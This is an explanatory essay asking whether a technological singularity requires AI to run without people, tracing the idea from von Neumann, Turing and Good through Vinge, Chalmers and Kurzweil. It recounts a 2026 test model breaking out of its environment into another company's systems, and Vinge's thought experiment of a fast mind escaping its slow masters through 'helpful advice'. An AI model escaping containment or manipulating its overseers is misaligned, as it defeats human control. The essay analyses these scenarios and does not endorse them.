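# Must a system be independent of people to count as a singularity?

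## What independence means, and three claims about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress goes beyond what unaided humans can understand or control. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero. Most accounts of the technological singularity assume that if people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design a better one, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

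Two newer terms are used alongside "singularity". Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether that takes days or decades.

None of these terms, as stated, settles whether the machines still need people. This matters because prominent people now claim that the singularity is under way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed in July 2026 that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at an International Monetary Fund meeting that October that it had begun. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) explains that he meant AI is speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep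 up. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, had already objected to Altman's version because people can still shut AI off. Whether that objection succeeds depends on what the word "singularity" requires.

### What the definitions require

Three authors most shaped how people use the term "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, set out the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The philosopher David Chalmers turned it into an argument with numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010).

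| Author | What marks the singularity | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence comes into being and drives progress | They lose control of events |
| Kurzweil | Technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly | They merge with the technology |
| Chalmers | Each generation of intelligent machines creates a more intelligent one | They may build the first, and enhanced people may count among its successors |

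Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He described the change as a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and added that a superhumanly intelligent machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is the closest his definition comes to independence, and it concerns human control. A machine could refuse all orders and still need people to run the power station. Vinge's routes to the singularity even include computer networks combined with their users, which would make people working parts of the superhuman entity.

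Kurzweil gave a sharper test in *So what is the singularity?* (2005), a set of questions and answers from the same year as his book. He wrote that machine intelligence will have access to its own design and will improve itself in an ever faster cycle, and that the singularity comes when "non-enhanced" human intelligence can no longer follow. He put the date at 2045. The book chapter contains the plainest statement of independence by any of the three authors. Summarizing Good, Kurzweil wrote there of machines designing their next generation "without human intervention". That phrase is Kurzweil's own and does not appear in the passage he quotes from Good. It also covers only design work. Beyond design, Kurzweil expected people and machines to become one civilization with no distinction between them, and in such a world it is hard to say what machines managing "without people" would mean.

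Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity". In a loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite in finite time. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and machines start doing the work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. Chalmers granted that known physics rules out such infinities, but he thought the process might still run far past human capacity. His core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the infinities.

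His argument for it uses three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which are things that keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones, such as a war, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention.

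The key step, from AI+ to AI++, rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, although he found the thesis plausible for at least some capacities.

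These premises don't require machines to manage without people. The creator at the start of the sequence may be human. Chalmers also counted brains with computer implants as artificial, so an intelligent enough person with an implant would qualify as AI+, although he suspected that anything with a biological core would be at best a first stage. From the second step on, each system creates the next, so ordinary people no longer do the design work. Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature "run out of steam" for want of resources, and that the same could happen here. He thus accepted that a shortage of resources such as energy or money might stop a singularity, but he did not make independence from outside supplies part of the definition.

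Looser uses of the term make little difference to this. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* compares four of them, which range from fast-improving technology disrupting single industries to Vinge's idea of a future that people cannot foresee. In one of the four, people depend on superintelligent AI, which decides their fate much as humans now decide the fate of gorillas.

Independence is more central to some accounts of recursive self-improvement. Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, a newspaper explainer on the claims of 2026, describes recursive self-improvement as a machine improving its own successor with no human directing the work. Shivam points out that Altman claimed less in a 2025 essay, where he wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. Independence in this narrower sense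 means only that no human directs the work, and a system could have it without being independent in any other way.

### Four ways of needing people

A system can need people for direction, research, operation and physical production. It could stop needing them for one of these and still need them for the rest.

Direction means deciding what to attempt, what to start, and when to stop. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News described the technology as having hacked another company on its own. Marcus replied that a human at OpenAI had launched the run and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in. Both descriptions can be true, because a person started the exercise and the model then did something its makers had not planned. Direction comes in degrees, and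 a system may need a person to start it but not to choose the steps that follow.

Research work means making AI better by having ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging results. Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, and that AI "is contributing to its own development". The researchers are still part of that process. One reason they might be hard to remove is that current systems do not keep learning from their work, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes. He sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he compares using current systems to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

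Operation means keeping an existing system running, which takes power, hosting, money and repair. A chatbot answers questions only as long as a company pays for its electricity and technicians replace failed servers. As early as 1993, Vinge thought that existing computer systems would break under their own complexity without the advice their administrators exchanged on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups.

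Physical production means making new chips, robots and power plants. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most of the advanced processors that AI runs on, using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and both companies employ tens of thousands of people. Clark notes that AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely and without supervision, but building a machine is much harder than operating one, and building the factory that makes it is harder still. Kurzweil expected that in the 2020s table-top devices would make almost any product from cheap raw materials. Such devices would remove much of this dependence on people, but as of 2026 nobody has built one.

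There is reason to expect these needs to end at different times, if they end at all. Chalmers observed that the argument for an explosion works for any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. Other capacities explode along with it only to the extent that they correlate with it. Programming skill may correlate well with skill at AI research, but for a machine without hands, it may hardly correlate at all with the ability to replace a burnt-out electrical transformer.

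### Self-sustaining and self-sufficient

The word "independent" can refer to two properties that people often confuse. A process is self-sustaining if its own output is enough to keep it going at the same or a rising rate, whether or not it draws on outside supplies. A system is self-sufficient if it could keep running and reproducing after all people were gone.

A forest fire is self-sustaining. Once it has started, the heat of each burning tree ignites others, so nobody has to keep lighting it. But it still depends entirely on wood and oxygen that it did not make, and it stops at a wide river. AI research could be similar. If each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner, the research would be self-sustaining, even if people still ran the power stations and made the chips.

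A system could also be self-sufficient without a takeoff. A colony of solar-powered robots that mine ore, make parts and build exact copies of themselves could sustain itself for a million years without producing a better robot.

The comparison with fire fails in one respect, because trees cannot decide to stop burning, but the people who supply an AI system with power and chips might refuse to continue. How much that possibility restrains the system depends on whether the suppliers notice a reason to refuse, whether they can act together, and what they would lose by refusing.

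### The three claims

The claim that a singularity requires independence from people can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The definitional claim is that nothing counts as a singularity unless it runs without people. Evidence for or against it comes from how the term is used, especially how the writers who established it used it and what they would have said about hard cases. Suppose AI systems made a century of scientific progress in a year and no unaided person could follow their work, but people still staffed every power plant. Anyone who would call this a singularity rejects the claim. A writer can define the term more strictly, but a definition cannot show what will happen, so the other two claims need their own evidence.

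The causal claim is that a takeoff cannot happen until AI can run without people. This is an empirical claim, and the word "cannot" makes it a strong one. A single workable path on which AI goes far beyond human ability while still needing people for something would refute it. Establishing it would require showing that every path passes through a bottleneck, a step that cannot be sped up as long as AI needs people. Relevant evidence includes models of economic growth, which show how total output changes when some inputs grow faster than others, and measurements of how much AI research AI already does and how much further progress each gain brings. Chalmers thought that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, which counts against the claim, but he gave no calculation. The answer may also depend on what people are needed for. Waiting for a human researcher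 to have the next idea could hold up every generation of software, while a need for human electricians might only limit how many machines can run.

The control claim is that machines cannot take over until they can do without people. A takeoff and a takeover could each happen without the other, so evidence about growth rates does not settle this claim. The claim depends more on who could withhold electricity, chips or repairs, how quickly they could do so, and whether machines could still get these things by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening people. History is also relevant, because kings and armies have ruled the farmers they depended on for food.

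Marcus's claim that people can shut AI off is about their control over its operation. He adds that they don't do so mainly out of greed, which weakens the point somewhat, because owners have less control over a system when they have strong reasons not to shut it off. Vinge argued the other side with a thought experiment in which you are locked in a house by masters who want your help but think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, he argued, you could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. The prisoner depends on the masters for everything, yet escapes because they follow the advice. This is only an analogy, and it assumes both an enormous advantage in speed and masters who act on what they are told.

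## The idea of a critical size, from 1948 to 1993

The idea that machines could start a runaway process grew out of a puzzle about reproduction. Animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long stretches of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Machines seem to work the other way. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. Any machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of its product, plus the equipment to follow it, so it ought to be more complicated than what it builds. Each generation of machines would then be simpler than the last, and the line would soon end.

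The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this conflict in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 symposium paper, by describing an automaton (a machine that follows fixed rules) that can copy itself.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The machine consists of a constructor, a copier, a controller and a set of instructions. The constructor builds whatever the instructions describe. The copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them. The controller has the constructor build the machine described, then has the copier duplicate the instructions, puts the duplicate inside the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe a constructor, a copier and a controller, the machine builds all three and adds a copy of the instructions, so the result is identical to the original.

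This works because the machine uses the instructions twice, once as orders to carry out and once as a text to copy. The instructions therefore don't have to contain a description of themselves, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. Von Neumann compared them to a gene, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

The same constructor can build machines larger and more complicated than itself, because longer instructions supply the extra complication. The instructions can also describe an additional product, which the machine makes each time it reproduces. If an accident alters the description of that product, the machine still copies itself, but it and its descendants make something different. Von Neumann concluded that below some minimum level, complication probably degenerates from one generation to the next, and that above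 it complication can become "self-supporting and even increasing". In lectures the following year he spoke of a critical size above which the building of machines by machines "can become explosive", with each one producing others more capable than itself. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts but had no good estimate.

This argument removes a supposed barrier, but it doesn't show that any machine will write better instructions than the ones it received. In evolution, random changes supply new instructions and natural selection discards the bad ones. A machine that improved its own design would have to do both itself, but von Neumann's constructor only carries out designs.

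Von Neumann's machine is also supplied with its materials. It sits in a reservoir where large numbers of ready-made parts float, of about a dozen kinds. He conceded that taking the parts as given left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half. The machine can therefore sustain itself in the reservoir, but it depends on something else to keep the reservoir full.

Von Neumann was more optimistic about repair. Engineers then designed computers to stop at the first error so that someone could find the fault, whereas a living body works around its faults. When the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked whether computers damaged in an air raid could replace their own parts, von Neumann replied that machines could certainly repair themselves under suitable conditions. He blamed the difficulty on materials, since injured tissue tends to heal but metal does not.

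*The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes a recollection of a conversation with von Neumann about technology changing ever faster and approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and the quoted passage does not mention machines that build machines.

### Turing's atomic pile

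In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing applied the idea of a critical size to thought. He was answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, which he attributed to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about a planned mechanical computer in the 1840s. On that view, a person puts an idea into the machine, and the machine responds and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, then the name for a nuclear reactor.

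When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some escape through the surface of the pile, other materials absorb some, and the rest may split further nuclei. A large pile has less surface for its volume than a small one, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. Below a certain size, the disturbance caused by one incoming neutron dies away, but above that size it grows, in Turing's version until it destroys the pile.

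Turing thought that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few are "super-critical", meaning that one idea may lead to a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made super-critical, but he described this comparison and the next one as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

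Turing's "less than one idea in reply" describes a multiplication factor below 1, where the factor is the average number of new events that each event causes. If the factor is 0.9, one event causes 0.9 others on average, those cause 0.81, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 events in all. If the factor is 1.01, each generation is 1 percent larger than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

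| Multiplication factor | Total events from one starting event | Activity after 100 generations, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 1 | No limit | 1 |
| 1.01 | No limit | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 13,800 |

A process just above the threshold can look much like one just below it for a long time. After 1,000 generations, though, activity at a factor of 1.01 is about 21,000 times its starting level, while at 0.99 it has almost vanished. The factor alone doesn't determine how long this takes in days or years, because that also depends on the length of a generation.

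A machine above the critical size no longer needs a continuing supply of whatever is being multiplied, which in Turing's example is ideas, though it still needs electricity. Suppose people give a machine ten ideas a day and its factor is 0.9. Once the process has settled down, the machine and the people together produce 100 ideas a day. The machine has multiplied human thought tenfold, but its output dies away if people stop contributing. At a factor above 1, its output could keep growing after people had contributed a single idea.

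A real pile depends on people in several other ways. Builders stack the graphite and uranium, and miners and chemists supply the fuel. Operators slide in control rods, which absorb neutrons and can push the factor below 1. The reaction sustains itself only as long as these conditions hold. If a process starts with a factor of 1.1, and wear or lack of fuel lowers the factor by 0.01 in each generation, activity peaks at 1.7 times its starting level after ten generations and then declines. So a factor above 1 today doesn't prove that growth will be unlimited. The rods can control the reaction only if someone inserts them before it has grown too far.

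The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the comparison to argue that self-improving AI could take off suddenly, and some researchers have recently looked for the same threshold in models of AI research.

Turing's own plan for a thinking machine still depended on people. He estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write the program of an adult mind directly, so he proposed to program something like a child's mind and educate it. The machine would have no legs, so it could not go out to fill the coal scuttle. He did not think this mattered, because the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that teaching requires only some form of two-way communication. He also expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine, so people might stop understanding a machine while it still depended on them for physical work.

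### Turing on control

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) predicted that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His reasons were that machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. Neither reason implies that machines could manage without people. A computer of 1951 lasted only as long as engineers kept replacing its parts, so a machine that never dies needs people or other machines to maintain it.

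Turing compared this future to the one in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). A treatise within the novel argues that many people already spend their lives tending machines. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to build them, it replies that red clover needs bumblebees to pollinate it, yet nobody concludes that clover cannot reproduce. Butler was writing satire, but in his picture machines gain the upper hand through human service and never stop needing it.

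In another talk that year, Turing suggested that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Marcus makes a similar point against Altman today. Turing said that even if this worked, humanity would feel greatly humbled, but he did not say that it would fail. He saw that machines' dependence on electricity could give people control. He still expected machines to take control, but never explained how they would stop people from turning off the power. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him calling the prospect of machines taking control "remote" but "not astronomically remote" and placing it, if it came at all, within the next millennium.

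### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. His *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) already used the word "explosion". He wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can put it to work designing a better one. People will then, he predicted, hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody will need to work any more. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

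The line about work is the closest these early authors come to describing machines that run the world on their own, since power stations and factories are places of work. But in Good's account, the explosion starts when a machine is good enough at design, and the end of human labour is one of its results. The causal claim requires the reverse order.

Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which they usually cite with the year 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

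Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. By definition, the first ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, but it may not be able to design a better version of itself. Someone can be far better at chess than everyone else in town and still find it hard to improve. Good's premises establish only one step, and a continuing explosion also requires something like Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

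Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations, such as the one on organism.earth's web page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, omit this proviso and so make the claim unconditional. The full sentence describes human dependence on the machine, since people would no longer need to invent things but would need its advice on how to control it. Good did not discuss whether the machine would need anything from people in return.

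He still wanted people to build it. He began his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also expected it to be "ultraparallel", meaning that it would carry out a very large number of operations at once, which would have taken a great deal of hardware with 1960s technology. His argument has a gap here, because the definition covers only intellectual activities, and a factory could take years to build a successor that the machine had designed overnight.

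### A factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, a group of academics and NASA engineers studied what it would take for machines to do the building as well. Their report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, includes designs for a factory on the Moon that makes more factories. Instead of von Neumann's reservoir, the factory would use lunar soil. Robots would dig it up, a chemical plant would extract useful elements from it, and other machines would make parts and assemble them. Sunlight would supply the power.

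For a design exercise, the study assumed a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes that could produce its own mass in new equipment in about a year. Nobody has built such a factory or tested whether it could work at that speed.

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system can make. The study's figure of 90 to 96 percent came from earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which considered factories that did not copy themselves, although people sometimes cite it as a finding about the lunar factory. The report called the missing 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts", by analogy with the small amounts of substances that a body needs but cannot make. Its examples were light and hard to manufacture, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The report also discussed closure of information, which would be incomplete if people or computers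 on Earth had to supervise the factory.

A 100-tonne factory with 96 percent closure by mass needs 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. If every factory makes one copy a year, there are 1,024 factories after ten years. Making the 1,023 copies would take 4,092 tonnes of imports. Including the original factory, about 4,200 tonnes sent from Earth would have yielded 102,400 tonnes of factory, about 24 times as much.

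But the imports grow as fast as the factories, from 4 tonnes in the first year to 2,048 in the tenth. Suppose rockets can deliver at most 400 tonnes a year, enough for 100 copies. The factories double every year until there are 128, after seven years. They could otherwise keep doubling, but the 4 percent they import now limits them to 100 new factories a year. Growth becomes linear, and it takes nine more years to pass 1,024.

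That result gives the causal claim some support, because a small need for outside supplies can become a bottleneck. But it doesn't establish the claim, because the factories multiplied more than a hundredfold before the limit took effect, and a supplier could remove the limit by expanding deliveries fast enough. Whether such a limit prevents a takeoff depends on how far growth can go before reaching it.

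The example also shows why closure by mass is a poor guide to control. Suppose engineers learn to make ball bearings and instruments on the Moon, which raises closure from 96 to 99 percent and cuts imports from 4 tonnes per copy to 1, but all the computer chips still come from Earth. Whoever supplies the chips can stop all further copying once any stockpile runs out, though the existing factories may run until their own chips fail. Chips remain among the hardest products to make, and today's supply of chips and robots poses the same problem on a far larger scale.

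### Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that people built to think. By 1993, Vinge had described four routes to superhuman intelligence, and people remain part of the process in most of them.

| Route | What becomes superhumanly intelligent | Where people are |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | A computer that is "awake" | Outside it |
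| Networks | A large computer network together with its users | Among its working parts |
| Interfaces | A person joined very closely to a computer | One half of the system |
| Biology | A person with an improved brain | The enhanced person is the result |

Only the first route removes people from the thinking. The interface route has a forerunner in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a 1960 paper by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He imagined a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work that prepares for insights and decisions. He expected the pair to perform intellectual operations much more effectively than a person alone. People would still direct the work and do much of the research, and Vinge thought a close enough partnership of this kind could count as superhuman.

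People may be part of a system without directing it. An engineer with a computer wired to her brain might still decide what to work on, but a person using a network that has "woken up" could be more like a neuron, which contributes to a thought without choosing or understanding it. The network might then escape human control while all its users were still taking part. It would also run on cables and computers that people had installed for other purposes and were still paying to power.

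Vinge observed that the first three routes depend on improvements in computer hardware. In 1993 people ran the hardware industry, so even his fully artificial route began with a large human supply chain. He did not say that the supply chain had to become automatic before superhuman intelligence could appear.

None of these writers required a self-sufficient machine. Von Neumann assumed a supply of parts, Turing assumed electricity, and Good asked only that the machine outdo people at design. They all required some process to keep itself going, whether that was copying, thinking or designing. This counts heavily against the definitional claim, since these writers shaped the idea and described a runaway without asking whether machines could survive alone. It is much weaker evidence against the causal claim because, apart from the NASA group, which had to plan a cargo, they did not work out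 what happens when a growing process needs more and more from people who supply it at a limited rate.

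## Kurzweil's claim that machine intelligence will drive its own progress, from 1999

Good and Vinge each guessed roughly when superhuman machines would arrive, but Kurzweil tried to calculate it. He had begun charting technology trends to time the release of his inventions, which included reading and speech-recognition machines. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has kept that date ever since. In the test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

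### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so each generation takes less time than the one before. In a talk for the website Edge from about 2001, he gave the example of computer design. The first designers drew their circuits with pen and paper, but later designers could use computers to create a very complex system in a couple of days.

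Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, added a second feedback, in which companies invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005. He therefore expected the power of information technology, which he thought was doubling about every year, to double faster and faster. He claimed that technology as a whole was accelerating more slowly, with the rate of fundamental innovation doubling every decade. Ten doublings in a century multiply the rate by 1,024, which is why he expected roughly 1,000 times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth.

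People took part in every step of the progress behind this law. Engineers used the tools, and customers paid for the products. The record of that progress may support a forecast of further acceleration, but it can't show that machines would produce it by themselves.

Kurzweil considered the objection that acceleration must end when change becomes too fast for people to follow. He replied that machines would take over the thinking, so that progress "will not be limited to human mental speeds". Good's ultraintelligent machine starts an intelligence explosion, whereas Kurzweil's machines keep an existing acceleration from stalling. A glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reports that Yudkowsky sorts the two men into different schools for this reason, Kurzweil into accelerating change and Good into intelligence explosion.

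Kurzweil thus accepts a weak form of the causal claim, that progress can't keep accelerating if it has to wait for unaided human thought. But people could still take part if machines sped up their thinking.

### From human-level AI to 2045

In *Questions and Answers*, Kurzweil estimated that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to match a human brain. For the software, he expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how each region functions and copy its methods. He expected the hardware and software together to produce human-level AI by the end of the 2020s.

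He argued that such a machine would surpass people almost at once because it would combine human abilities with those that computers already have. It would be much faster, remember billions of facts exactly, and be able to copy what it had learned to other machines. A person who knows French can't transfer that knowledge directly to a friend. Since designing technology is one of the human abilities, the machine could also work on its own source code, which would start the redesign cycle that ends in the singularity.

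Kurzweil illustrated the speed by imagining 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster. They would do a thousand years of work in one year and use some of that work to make themselves faster still. At a million times today's speed, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

The date of 2045 doesn't come from a model of this cycle. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it comes from a count of hardware:

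1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. That equals the capacity of all human brains together, on Kurzweil's estimate.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's spending will buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

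Kurzweil considered a billionfold margin large enough to count as a singularity. His calculation assumes that somebody keeps spending a trillion dollars a year on computers. It measures how much computing exists but doesn't address who directs it.

The last step, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, takes thirty doublings, so completing it between the early 2030s and 2045 requires one every five or six months. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still predicts the singularity for 2045, but he reports that the computing power a dollar can buy doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, thirty doublings take forty years, which would move the date to the 2070s.

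In his 2005 book, Kurzweil comes closest to claiming full independence in an invented conversation. A character named after Charles Darwin remarks that machines at human level could design their own successors, which "closes the loop". Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, adds, "And humans would be out of the loop." Kurzweil's own character does not dispute this and objects only when someone suggests that the process would be slow. But Kurzweil does not claim in that chapter, in *Questions and Answers*, or in the summary he published the next year that progress will need no human direction at all. In his own voice, he makes the narrower claim that machines will redesign themselves faster than unenhanced people can understand.

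### Whether the curves continue

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. He found the same pattern in fifteen lists from different sources, so he concluded that it didn't depend on his own choice of events.

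On the chart, life began about four billion years ago, and complex cells came two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before Kurzweil's book, and the Web followed fourteen years later. In both cases, the gap is about half the time that remained until the book's publication. If every gap followed this pattern, the gaps would shrink like the terms of Chalmers's infinite series, and infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2005. That didn't happen, so nobody can simply extend the chart's line into the future. The pattern may partly reflect how people compile such lists, because they know more about recent events and so list them in finer detail.

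The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped the milestones from these lists into clusters, and Kurzweil used the result as further evidence. Modis drew a very different conclusion, arguing in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which rises like an exponential at first and then levels off. He thought the rate of change was already near its peak.

Exponential growth and an S-curve are hard to tell apart early on. In the standard S-curve, a quantity at 1 percent of its ceiling grows only 1 percent more slowly than it would without a ceiling. At 10 percent of the ceiling, growth is 10 percent slower, and it doesn't fall by half until the halfway point. Early data therefore can't establish that there is no ceiling, or that there is a low one.

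Kurzweil granted that every particular technology runs into limits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then replaced them with transistors. He counted five such stages in computing and expected a sixth, three-dimensional molecular computing, once flat chips reached their limit in about 2020. He put the physical limit for a two-pound computer at 10⁴² calculations per second, 10 quadrillion times the capacity of all human brains. That limit is high enough to rebut the claim that physics will soon stop the growth, but it doesn't show that anyone will find the next technology in time, and so far people have had to find each one.

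Kurzweil has also relied on the idea that exponential growth has a "knee", after which it becomes explosive. In 2005, he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 that the steep part had begun in the early 2020s. But an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so it has no knee. The apparent bend moves when someone redraws the graph on a different scale.

The writer Kevin Kelly criticized the argument from exponential growth in an essay called "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, and not to infinity. On this reading, the singularity is a limit to what people can foresee now, which leaves open whether the machines beyond that limit still need people.

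Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the software half of the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level AI would require a scientific understanding of how people think, and that a "complexity brake" slows progress toward it. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Faster computers don't remove this brake. Since people would have to do this research before any machine could take over, the self-improving cycle might not start for a very long time.

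Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than Allen thought, because the genome that specifies it is small. He had made the same argument in the Edge talk, where he put the genome at 800 million bytes and estimated that removing repetition would reduce it to 23 million, less than a word-processing program. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a short set of instructions can produce something that takes a very long time to understand. In von Neumann's machine, the instructions produce something only because a constructor can read them. The genome likewise works only inside a living cell, and the brain it produces then learns for years.

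Later developments have gone partly against both men. The AI systems of the 2020s learned from large amounts of text and other data, without their makers first having to explain human thought. Allen's brake therefore didn't prevent the progress he doubted, but that progress didn't come from Kurzweil's detailed map of the brain either. A similar brake might still slow AI research if each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Researchers began to measure this in the 2020s.

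Other doubts concern human behaviour. Kurzweil pointed out that information technology had grown smoothly through wars and depressions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less confident in *The Singularity Is Far*, where he saw progress as a few fragile victories. He thought human folly could now, for the first time, leave no survivors to start again. His objection matters only if progress still depends on people when such a disaster happens.

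### Desktop factories and the forecast record

A program that rewrites itself still needs someone to make its chips and supply its power. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, to do both. The table-top devices he forecast for the 2020s would make the chips. Solar panels built the same way would capture 0.03 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, enough to meet the world's energy needs in 2030, and small fuel cells would store the energy wherever people used it. If this happened, machines would no longer depend on a few giant chip factories or on central power stations.

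In *Reinventing humanity*, an essay for the magazine The Futurist, Kurzweil (2006) asked whether AI or nanotechnology would come first. A human-level AI could solve the remaining design problems of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could also provide the computers and brain scans needed for the AI. He predicted that nanotechnology would come first, with the key breakthroughs around 2025 and human-level AI in 2029. On that timeline, desktop factories would already exist when the first machines able to redesign themselves appeared.

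The order now looks likely to be reversed, with human-level AI arriving before any desktop factory. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to mature in the 2030s. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, it will almost certainly run on chips from conventional factories that employ thousands of people.

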